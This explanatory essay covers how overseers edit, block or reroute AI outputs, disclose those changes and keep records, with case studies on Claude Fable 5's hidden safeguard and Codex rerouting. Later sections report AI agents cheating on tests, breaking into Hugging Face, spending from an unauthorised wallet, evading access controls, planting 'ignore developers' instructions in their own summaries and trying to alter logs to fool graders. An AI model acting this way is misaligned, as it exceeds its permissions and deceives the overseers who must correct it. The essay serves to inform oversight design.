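Checking the whole action means running all the tests on the complete program, or reading every argument of a tool call together. A reviewer who reread the email to Dana after removing the attachment would see that the first sentence no longer made sense. It is easy to undo changes to code on a separate branch, a draft in a folder or a record with a backup. Nobody can reliably undo a sent email, a payment to a stranger or the deletion of the only copy of a file.

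The rule favors rejection even for small mistakes. If the agent has mistyped Dana's address in a harmless email, the overseer should reject the call and supply the right address. This takes one extra step, but the agent then sends the email itself and has an accurate record of where it went. When an edit does meet the conditions, the message to the agent can be short: "A reviewer changed the output folder to /tmp/sandbox. Use that folder from now on." LangChain's newer mode lets a developer supply such a note. With Anthropic's "approve with changes", the developer has to find another way to tell Claude about the edit, or reject the call and let Claude make the corrected one.

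OpenAI's advice for agents that can take sensitive cybersecurity actions is stricter and doesn't include editing. Developers should compare each proposed tool call with the scope the customer approved, deny unauthorised actions, and pause ambiguous or high-risk ones until a person approves them. Under this advice, the email to Dana should be denied because nobody had approved RouteCheck. If the company had approved RouteCheck to receive postcodes but had never discussed names, the call would be ambiguous and a person should decide. That person might reasonably edit the file down to postcodes while it is still a draft, then check it and tell the agent. An overseer should deny an unauthorised action even when a small edit would make it harmless, because the agent has misunderstood or ignored its limits and an edit doesn't correct that.

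OpenAI also recommends limits on file and network access that work independently of the review, and says that an action should not run when no review is available. Developers should test this with their own settings. In LangChain, a developer can write a rule for which calls need review, and the framework applies the rule again when the agent resumes. If the call no longer needs review, the tool runs and the framework ignores the reviewer's decision, even a rejection. Suppose the rule requires review only outside office hours, which start at 9:00. If the agent pauses on an email at 8:50 and the reviewer rejects it at 9:05, the email is still sent.

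## Telling the recipient that an output was changed

An agent that doesn't know its action was edited plans its next step as if the original action had happened. People who don't know an answer was edited can also be misled, and they often don't have the original to compare it with.

Sometimes a step or a caveat goes missing, as in the earlier bleach example, where the advice that remains reads like complete instructions.

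An edit can also lead people to credit a model with words it didn't write. Suppose the delivery company is comparing how two models reply to angry customers. If a rewriter has already removed sneering remarks from one model's replies, that model will seem the more polite of the two, and the company may then use it somewhere without a rewriter.

A recipient can also mistake a weaker answer for the model's best. Suppose a developer at the company asks for a faster way to plan routes, and the overseer passes her question to a less capable model without telling her. That model finds nothing. She concludes that the best model available couldn't find one, and drops an idea that would have worked.

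A block seldom misleads the recipient, because a refusal gives her no answer to rely on. If the overseer had blocked the whole bleach answer, the user would have known that she had no instructions and could have read the label on the bottle. A block can mislead when it looks like an answer. If a program that scans code for security holes returns an empty list whenever a monitor blocks its report, the developer will think her code is clean.

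A notice matters most where a false belief would do the most harm. In the earlier formula for the loss from editing, a notice reduces *m*, the chance that an edit misleads somebody. If it cuts *m* from 2% to 0.5% and the example's other values stay the same, the residual harm rate at which editing breaks even with blocking rises only from 2.8% to 3.3%. But if misleading somebody causes a loss of 50 instead of 5, editing without a notice is worse than blocking even when the editor never fails, while editing with a notice breaks even at a residual harm rate of 1.9%.

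### The hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a 319-page system card. For cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers), the safeguards switched to Claude Opus 4.8, and users could see the switch. According to the original card, the safeguards for requests about building frontier AI models "will not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would not fall back to a different model. Anthropic has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026) quotes it at length.

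Instead, Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective. The passage listed three methods: changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (numbers that push a model's internal activations in a chosen direction), and parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights. The targets included systems that prepare training data, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. For the person reading the answer, this has the same effect as a silent edit, although strictly speaking it isn't one, because Anthropic weakened the model before it wrote anything and no better original existed.

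Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of requests affected within those organisations would be much higher. If nearly all the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguards would have weakened about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send much more than average, but even at ten times the average, the share would be 3%.

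Anthropic said the safeguards were meant to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with less protection. Its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models, and the safeguards would enforce that ban against the companies most willing to ignore it. After the backlash, Anthropic also gave a national-security reason. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who wanted to stop US adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips.

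In a statement that Willison reproduced on 11 June, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguards. It said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives". The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a user who sees a flag can reword the request until the flag disappears. A visible classifier therefore has to cover the rewordings too, and it then catches many innocent requests that use similar words.

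### What the critics objected to

Some critics objected to the secrecy and others to the restriction, and Anthropic's later change answered only the first group.

In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, accepted that Anthropic was entitled to its visible filters for biology and cybersecurity, though he found them annoying. He asked why requests about AI research didn't get a visible filter too, and took the difference as a sign that the company was protecting its market position. He also called a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him "categorically misaligned". He was partly worried about what might come next, such as a model that quietly manipulates a workplace because it considers a use of AI unsafe.

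Goldman (2026) collected other reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called the covert limits "secret sabotage" and thought they would help people who argue that AI safety is an excuse for monopoly. Two other critics raised objections that a notice would not address. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about medical research that depends on AI.

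According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics feared that academics would no longer be able to benchmark Fable 5 properly. A result in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows how a visible switch to another model helps testers interpret a score. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, without some of the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its trials, which probably explains most of the gap between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If the safeguards had invisibly weakened Fable 5 in those trials instead, an outside tester would have seen a lower score without knowing why.

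thezvi noticed that the secrecy was also in tension with another part of the card, where Anthropic lists undermining research at other large AI developers as one way a misaligned model could do harm. A developer who saw Fable 5 doing strangely poor work on a training system would have had to wonder whether the cause was Anthropic's safeguard, an ordinary mistake or sabotage by the model.

### The reversal

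Anthropic backed down late on Wednesday 10 June, the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff," its spokesperson said, and apologised. Requests flagged for frontier AI development would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. The card's changelog lists the new safeguard under 11 June. According to the changelog, Anthropic also removed a footnote about the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards but kept its account of how those safeguards affected the model.

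Anthropic told Goldman that, after the change, users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The filters that were already visible also produced false positives. When Understanding AI asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" on the same Wednesday, it was switched to the weaker model. A day later, the same question got a normal answer.

Openness did not fix everything at once either. Lambert credited Anthropic with a quick correction but wrote that it did not fully restore his trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to stop restricting AI research altogether. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article, published after the reversal, still described the original safeguard as a switch to a less capable model, which was actually its replacement.

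Section 7.6 of the revised card describes two concerns about the hidden version that had more to do with the model than with users. The first was that early prototypes made deployed copies of Mythos 5 fail repeatedly at reasoning, and the copies showed what Anthropic calls apparent distress. Anthropic then tracked distress through outward signs and probes of the model's internal activity, and found no increase in the version it launched. The second concern was that the safeguards might go against the model's preferences. Anthropic gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguards and interviewed them. Mythos 5 raised objections, and Anthropic says it had resolved the central ones by launch. Mythos 5 prefers the visible fallback, though it expresses some concerns about that too.

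The prototypes' failures matter to users whether or not a language model can suffer, which nobody knows. Weakening a model from the inside is imprecise. It was meant to make answers less useful, but early attempts produced a model that couldn't finish its reasoning. An answer from Opus 4.8 is at least the normal output of a model that Anthropic and others have tested.

### Codex users who found the switch in their logs

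OpenAI had a similar dispute four months earlier, though apparently because its notices weren't ready. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity capability, and the company rerouted risky-looking requests to GPT-5.2.

On 12 February 2026, a paying user who had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning found that it had become much slower and felt different. In *Ask HN* (2026), the user describes turning on Codex's logs and finding a response from "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11". The user adds that the rerouting later returned, even after they had verified their identity with OpenAI. On OpenAI's forum, a poster in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accuses the company of locking people out with false cybersecurity flags. The post includes a passage that reads like a statement from OpenAI, promising notices in every version of Codex and a link where people can verify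 themselves.

In the same discussion, another user complains that GPT-5.3-Codex is about three times slower than its predecessor and hopes that this is a launch-day problem. It may have been, but without a notice, users can't easily tell whether a slowdown comes from a busy server or a switch made for safety reasons.

By April the notices were in place, and according to Vaughan, users could report mistakes with the "/feedback" command. People had already reported flags on plainly harmless work, including one during routine cleanup of a program's interface. Users who see such a notice can at least report the actual problem.

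Codex users could see in their logs which model had answered. Under Anthropic's first safeguard, the logs would have correctly listed Fable 5, so users could not have used them to tell that the safeguard had been applied.

OpenAI tried a weaker form of disclosure in 2025, when ChatGPT began moving sensitive and emotional conversations to other models. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, as saying that it "will tell you which model is active when asked". TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports complaints about "silent overrides" and notes that users could not easily see when a switch had happened. Disclosure on request helps only people who already suspect a switch. It may not help even them much, because ChatGPT chose the model separately for each message. A harmless question about which model is active might go to the default model, whose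 answer would not reveal which model wrote the previous reply.

### Does silence stop bad actors?

The best argument for not telling the recipient is that an attacker can learn from a notice which attempts failed. Thezvi compares the notice to an oracle that anyone can consult to find out what the classifier catches.

Suppose one in ten rewordings of a request gets past the classifier, so an attacker needs ten attempts on average. With notices, he knows at once which attempt worked, but without them he has to test the ten answers to find the one at full strength. That takes about ten minutes if he asked for code whose speed he can measure in a minute, but it could take more than two months if he asked for a training method that takes a week to try out.

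Not disclosing an edit therefore hinders an attacker when answers are slow and expensive to check. But an honest engineer whom the classifier flags by mistake can't check her answer either. She may spend the same week on a method that the overseer has weakened, and unlike the attacker, she has no reason to suspect it. Silence works because users can't tell good answers from bad ones, so it protects most where a mistaken flag does the most damage.

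The worry about probing has some basis. Vaughan's guide for Codex users suggests replacing "Find vulnerabilities in the auth module" with a request to review the module for weaknesses before release. The advice is meant for developers with a legitimate purpose, but anyone can use the second wording. OpenAI's visible notices gave users a reason to look for wording that works and a way to know when they had found it.

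Telling the recipient that an output was edited shows an attacker where the boundary is, but so does a refusal. Operators who block harmful requests have always had this problem, and they deal with it by making the classifier harder to fool and watching for accounts that keep testing it. To be consistent, anyone who considers the signal too dangerous to give with an edit should also object to open refusals.

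Silence also affects far more people than it targets. Take an engineer at an AI company where the hidden safeguard weakens 3% of requests, and suppose that 10% of the model's other answers are poor for ordinary reasons. If every weakened answer is poor, the share of her poor answers that the safeguard caused is

0.03 / (0.03 + 0.97 × 0.10) = 24%.

She can't tell which quarter it is, so she has to doubt all of them. Many people whose requests the safeguard never affects will have the same doubts, because they don't know they were unaffected. Thezvi therefore argues that a visible switch affecting 0.3% of requests would do less harm than a hidden one affecting 0.03%, if the hidden one makes people worry about 3%. The 3% is a guess, but many people on social media were confident that the true rate was far above Anthropic's estimate, and a company can't easily prove them wrong when the safeguard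 is hidden.

Thezvi also points out in Anthropic's defence that every AI company limits its models in ways users don't see. Training makes a model less likely to write certain things, and users get no notice when this affects an output. But a limit from training is present whenever anyone uses the model, so testers can find it and publish the results. A hidden safeguard that acts only on selected requests makes the model perform worse than its published results for only some customers.

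Anthropic published its plan in the card, which rivals could also read, so the safeguard's existence was public and only which answers it had weakened was secret. But a paragraph on page 13 of a long technical document doesn't reach the person reading a particular answer. Mythos 5 made a similar point when Anthropic asked for its views on the constitution that sets out how it should behave. It wrote that "honesty-to-the-system is not honesty-to-the-person", because most users have not read the company's published norms.

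Satisfaction ratings like those in Zheng and colleagues' study don't help much in deciding whether to tell the recipient, because readers can't object to an omission they haven't noticed. The Fable 5 case is a better guide to how people react once they learn of a hidden limit, though the loudest critics were AI researchers whose own work was at stake.

The overseer should tell the recipient about any change that could affect what the recipient believes or does. If telling them would be too dangerous, the overseer should block the output instead. For corrections to spelling or layout, a general statement in the product's documentation is enough.

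### What a useful notice contains

Readers learn almost nothing useful from a label such as "This response may have been modified", particularly if it appears under every answer. For the bleach answer, the company could write: "Our safety filter removed a sentence from this answer because it mentioned a poisonous gas. Please read the safety instructions on the bottle before you use the bleach. If you think the filter made a mistake, report it here." The user learns what kind of content was removed, who removed it and how to appeal. She also learns what to do in the meantime, which is probably what she needs most.

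The notice should appear where the change was made. If it comes at the end of a long answer, the reader won't know which paragraph was changed, and she may follow the instructions in the answer before reaching the notice.

A notice that says what kind of thing changed needs careful wording, because it can reveal what the overseer removed. "We removed Maria Okafor's medical condition" discloses that she has one, and even "a health detail" shows that the output contained health information. "Personal information about another customer" is safer. For dangerous material, naming the subject is usually enough. An honest developer can tell roughly what went wrong from the category that Anthropic's API attaches to a refusal. An attacker also learns the subject, but presumably knew it already, and the notice doesn't have to identify the words that triggered the flag.

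The reader also needs to know whether a fixed rule, another model or a member of staff made the change. If a different model wrote the answer, the notice should name that model for as long as it is answering and give the reason for the switch. A change to Codex's code, *Feat*, adds a "model/rerouted" message that apps can display. According to its description, the message is meant to be general enough to cover switches made for lack of capacity. If an app shows only the new model's name, developers can't tell whether to wait because the servers are full or appeal because a classifier flagged their work.

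| Response | What a notice might tell the customer |
|---|---|
| Redact | "We removed another customer's phone number here." |
| Rewrite | "Our safety system reworded this reply because the first version was discourteous. The delivery details are the same." |
| Resample | Usually nothing, unless the new answer leaves out something she asked for |
| Fallback | "A less capable model wrote this answer because our filter flagged your question as a security risk." |

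An overseer who resamples an answer doesn't need to tell the recipient, because the model she chose still wrote every word. But if the overseer told the model to leave something out on the second attempt, the answer should mention that instruction.

An appeal that can restore the original output helps the recipient more than a feedback button does. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces the company's instructions for reporting a mistaken flag: the "/feedback" command in Claude Code, a thumbs-down on the fallback in the Claude app, or an appeal form for API requests. Anthropic says that these reports help it tune the classifiers, which may spare other users the same mistake but doesn't give the affected user her answer. OpenAI comes closer to a remedy in its API, where a customer who has wrongly lost access to a cybersecurity model can ask support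 staff to restore it before the seven-day restriction ends. For a single edited answer, the equivalent would be a person who reviews the original and sends it if the flag was wrong.

The notice has to reach the person who will rely on the answer. Anthropic's API sends the delivery company's app a record of a switch, but the customer isn't told about it unless the app displays that record.

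## Keeping evidence of what the model did

A notice lets a customer know that something in her answer changed, but the people responsible for the model need to know what it wrote before the change. Editing can leave them without that evidence.

Suppose the delivery company's overseer rewrites every reply that leaks a neighbour's phone number and saves each rewrite over the original. A reviewer sampling last month's replies finds nothing wrong, because she is reading the overseer's rewrites. The company's count of leaks drops almost to zero. If the company later trains a new model on the stored replies, its engineers will assume that the old model wrote them. Blocking hides less, because a growing number of refusals at least makes somebody ask what the model wrote.

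### Two failure rates

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000,000 replies, of which 10,000 are harmful. The monitor catches 9,000 of the harmful ones, and the editor leaves 180 of those still harmful. Customers also receive the 1,000 that the monitor missed, so the failure rate in delivered replies is

(180 + 1,000) / 1,000,000 = 0.118%.

The model's own failure rate is 10,000 / 1,000,000, or 1%, which is more than eight times as high. The company needs both rates because it uses them for different decisions.

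| Decision | Figure that should inform it |
|---|---|
| Whether the service is safe enough for customers | The delivered rate, 0.118% |
| Whether to use the model somewhere without this overseer | The model's own rate, 1% |
| Whether a new version of the model behaves better | The model's own rate for each version |
| Whether to improve the monitor or the editor first | The 1,000 missed replies and the 180 failed edits |

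The delivered rate can improve while the model gets worse. Suppose a new version writes 20,000 harmful replies per million, and the same month the company installs a monitor that catches 97% of them. The monitor misses 600, and the editor still fails on 2% of the 19,400 it receives, which leaves another 388 harmful. Customers receive 988 harmful replies per million, down from 1,180, even though the model writes twice as many. A manager who saw only the delivered rate might approve the new version for a tool that nobody monitors.

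If the company keeps the flagged originals and people label them, it will find 9,000 failures, or 0.9% of replies, rather than the full 1%. To estimate the rest, somebody has to read a random sample of the replies that the monitor passed. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of harmless replies, it passes 971,200 replies, and a sample of 10,000 of them would contain about ten harmful ones.

### Training on edited answers

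Editing a model's output does the most damage to training when a reward goes to the wrong version. Suppose the model insults a customer, an editor removes the insult, and the customer gives the edited reply a thumbs-up. If the training system credits that rating to the model's original reply, the model becomes more likely to insult customers.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described the same mechanism in automated graders. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that when a scoring program misses a cheat, "it pays out anyway, and such cheats become more likely next time."

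Training a model to imitate the edited replies is safer, but the model also learns the editor's mistakes, such as leaving out a warning about bleach. If the company has stored and labelled both the original and edited replies, its engineers can leave out the bad edits and train the model to prefer each good edit to its original. Training against a monitor can also teach a model to hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect.

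### What to record

A useful record of one edit has seven parts. For the parcel reply, they might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | "Your parcel is with your neighbour at number 14. You can ring her on 555-0142 to collect it." |
| Edited version | "Your parcel is with your neighbour at number 14. Please knock there to collect it." |
| Reason | Another customer's phone number; monitor's score 0.91, threshold 0.80 |
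| Editor | Rewriting model, version 3, with no human review before delivery |
| Time | 14 July, 10:42 |
| Model version | Assistant, version 8, with the system prompt of 2 July |
| Outcome of review | Correct flag; the lookup had returned the neighbour's record |

The last part takes the most work, and companies will be tempted to skip it. Without it, they can't tell real leaks from false positives.

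A reviewer often also needs the customer's question and whatever the model had read. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing incident reports rely too much on public information, which leaves out an agent's reasoning and browsing history. In the parcel case, the lookup result shows that the fault lies in the database query, which a reviewer couldn't tell from the reply alone. For a resample or a fallback, the record should list every attempt, as Anthropic's does, and include the discarded text.

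The model must not be able to write or change the record of what it did. When a conversation grows too long for a model to read at once, some systems have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model inserted instructions into its own summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. A company that kept only the summaries would have had only the suspected model's own account of the conversations.

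The overseer should save the original output before editing it, and block the output if the save fails. OpenAI advises developers of cybersecurity agents to keep audit logs.

### What OpenAI found in its old records

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to cheat on a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then set up a public page of cases in which its models had misbehaved. By 16 October the page listed 19 cases. Most dated from May or June, and according to Forlini, OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI could investigate these cases only because it still had the original records, though they involved agents' actions rather than edited answers.

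On 26 June, a model that needed to make a payment during a test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers hadn't given it and spent money from it. OpenAI discovered this in September. The payment alone wouldn't rule out that the model had mistaken the wallet for test funds. But the stored reasoning shows that the model questioned whether it had permission, decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and went ahead. An engineer would fix a mix-up over wallets with clearer labels, but a model that finds a reason to dismiss its doubts about permission needs different training.

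Another model bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data. An automated grader marked some of its responses correct, and a person reading the figures would have had no reason to object to them either. In the same way, a person reading an edited reply cannot see how the model behaved.

OpenAI also searched millions of past runs for similar behaviour. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI says that cheating became more common during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, the rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. A log that counted messages without keeping them would have missed that rise.

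Storing the original outputs also lets a company test a new monitor on old failures. In July 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks on which a model had previously misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged that everything they missed was of low severity. The test probably overstates how well the safeguards work, since OpenAI already knew about these failures. But a company that had kept only edited outputs couldn't have run it, because the edits would have removed the misbehaviour the monitor was meant to detect.

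Records don't help outsiders if the company keeps them private. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gathered 24 incidents from public documents for *Documented AI Agent Incidents* and found that many came with too little information to grade easily.

In one case, outsiders had their own record of what AI agents did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki for programmers, most of them from OpenAI's agents. Someone had deleted the pages, but four researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI already knew about the episode. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, it had chosen not to publish the case because it resembled others it had shared.

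### When an edit should start an investigation

Repairing an output doesn't fix the cause of the error, such as the delivery company's faulty lookup. Leaving a cause in place can lead to serious harm, as the weeks before the Hugging Face breach show. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to agents using an internal software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use took the store down. Over the next two days, engineers rebuilt it, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the routes the agents had used. The tests resumed on 7 July. On 8 July, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same store, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

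The engineers fixed the flaws they had found, but the same model went back to the same test, in which no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents were looking for a way out largely because they couldn't do the work, and the repairs didn't change that. OpenAI acknowledges that it could have responded faster to some early signals. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

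An overseer should open an investigation, as well as editing or blocking, if any of these is true:

- The original could have caused serious harm.
- The model seems to have disguised something or tried to avoid the monitor.
- The same fault comes back after somebody has fixed it.
- Edits of one kind rise well above their usual rate.

A simple calculation can set the threshold for the last of these. Suppose the overseer normally masks four neighbours' numbers a day. If the leaks are independent, chance alone would produce a day with twelve or more about once in three years, so twelve is a good reason to check the lookup. An operator tracking hundreds of such counts needs a higher threshold to avoid a false alarm every few days.

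Suspension makes sense when the possible harm is severe and nobody can quickly rule it out. OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Most operators can suspend some of a model's functions instead of the whole model. The delivery company could switch off the lookup of neighbours' records and let the assistant keep answering questions about opening hours. If the assistant seemed to be evading the monitor, though, the company should take it offline until somebody understands why.

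### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of "frontier" models, which both laws define as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The delivery company has no duties under either law, but the company that built its model may.

Under California's SB 53, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's reporting rule takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), it allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one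 has. It has the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger.

Both states require a report to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

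Neither law requires a developer to keep the original of an edited output. The closest rule covers the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer may redact them to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redaction and keep the unredacted information for five years. The same rule would make sense for model outputs, except that five years is too long to keep personal details such as a neighbour's phone number.

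The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring a log. Systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, must record events automatically, and the companies that supply and use them must keep those logs for at least six months. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law. A parcel assistant would probably not count as high-risk.

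### Does a harm that an edit prevented count?

An output that an overseer edits usually doesn't count as a critical safety incident under California or New York law. Both states define the term in the same four ways, three of which require actual harm: death or injury from the theft or alteration of a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, or harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. If an overseer cuts the instructions for a nerve agent out of an answer and nobody is hurt, none of these three definitions applies.

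The fourth definition covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no harm results. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour don't count. So if the model had disguised the nerve agent instructions to get them past its developer's monitor, the developer might have to report the incident even though the overseer removed them. Its lawyers would need the original output, and preferably the model's reasoning, to decide, because the edited answer wouldn't show the disguise.

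This part of the definition may be narrow. Tyler Johnston, who founded the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover events like those on the German wiki. He is probably right about the wiki posts, which injured nobody. Some of the behaviour in OpenAI's technical report comes closer to meeting the definition. Models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to trick automated graders. OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but none changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. A regulator might consider those graders part of OpenAI's controls, but OpenAI could reply that the attempts failed and didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe.

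The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a separate category, "hazard", that fits averted harms better. Its public monitor of AI events justifies each label with an AI-generated explanation. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) classifies the deletions as an "incident" because people lost data. The OECD's *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) classifies the attacks as a "hazard" because they could plausibly cause harm but no harm had been reported.

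The reporting deadlines also give developers a reason not to read their logs of edits. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never reads its log may never have anything to report. An operator can avoid this by giving reviewers a deadline for checking edits, such as two working days for any edit in a severe category.

Developers can also report averted harms voluntarily. Fried and Sabin describe a procedure OpenAI announced in September 2026. Any employee can flag a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days if it needs no further investigation, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, especially those involving other companies, take longer. OpenAI says it will favour publication even when it isn't sure a case matters. A serious harm that only an edit prevented should be reported this way, because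 the next company to use the model may not have an overseer that edits its output.

### Privacy and zero-retention contracts

A store of original outputs contains everything the overseer thought nobody should see, including the neighbour's phone number, Maria Okafor's medical details and any working instructions for a weapon. One leak could expose years of redacted material.

The company should encrypt its stored records, limit access to a few reviewers and log each time one of them opens a record. It can also delete the sensitive item sooner than the rest of the record. For a leaked phone number, the masked text, the reason for the edit and the lookup result with personal details removed are enough to answer most later questions. If the company wants to know whether the same number keeps leaking, it can store a hash, a short code calculated from the number. It should calculate the hash with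 a secret key and store the key elsewhere. If the hash were calculated without a key, anyone who obtained the log could try all ten million seven-digit numbers until one produced the same code.

A company that deletes records too early loses evidence it will need later. Four of OpenAI's published incidents happened in June 2026, and the company learned of three of them only in August or September. A rule that deleted everything after 30 days would have destroyed the records of those three before anybody looked. The EU's six-month retention period would have been long enough for all four. A reasonable policy might keep ordinary personal data for a few weeks after review and records of serious cases for years.

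Some contracts forbid the provider to keep anything. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises eligible business customers that it won't retain their prompts or its models' responses after processing a request. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. But OpenAI says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and that its existing checks for these customers examine each interaction separately. If an overseer edits ten replies in such a system, each edit may seem to correct a small, isolated fault.

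OpenAI's proposed remedy, Private Safety Processing, runs automated safety checks across interactions. According to OpenAI's documentation, customers who combine it with zero retention have to provide storage that they control, so the customer can hold the evidence instead of OpenAI. This suits a hospital that wants to investigate its own assistant's mistakes, but it's less useful when the customer is trying to misuse the model. As a legal exception to zero retention, OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report apparent cases.

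A provider that can't keep the original output may still be able to keep a record without its content, if the contract allows that. The time, the model version, the type of harm and how the overseer responded would be enough to count failures, though not to explain them. That loss is acceptable when the edit only masked a phone number, but not when the harm is serious. In that case, the provider should block the output and tell the customer which category of harm it fell into. The customer then at least knows about the failure and can investigate what led to it.
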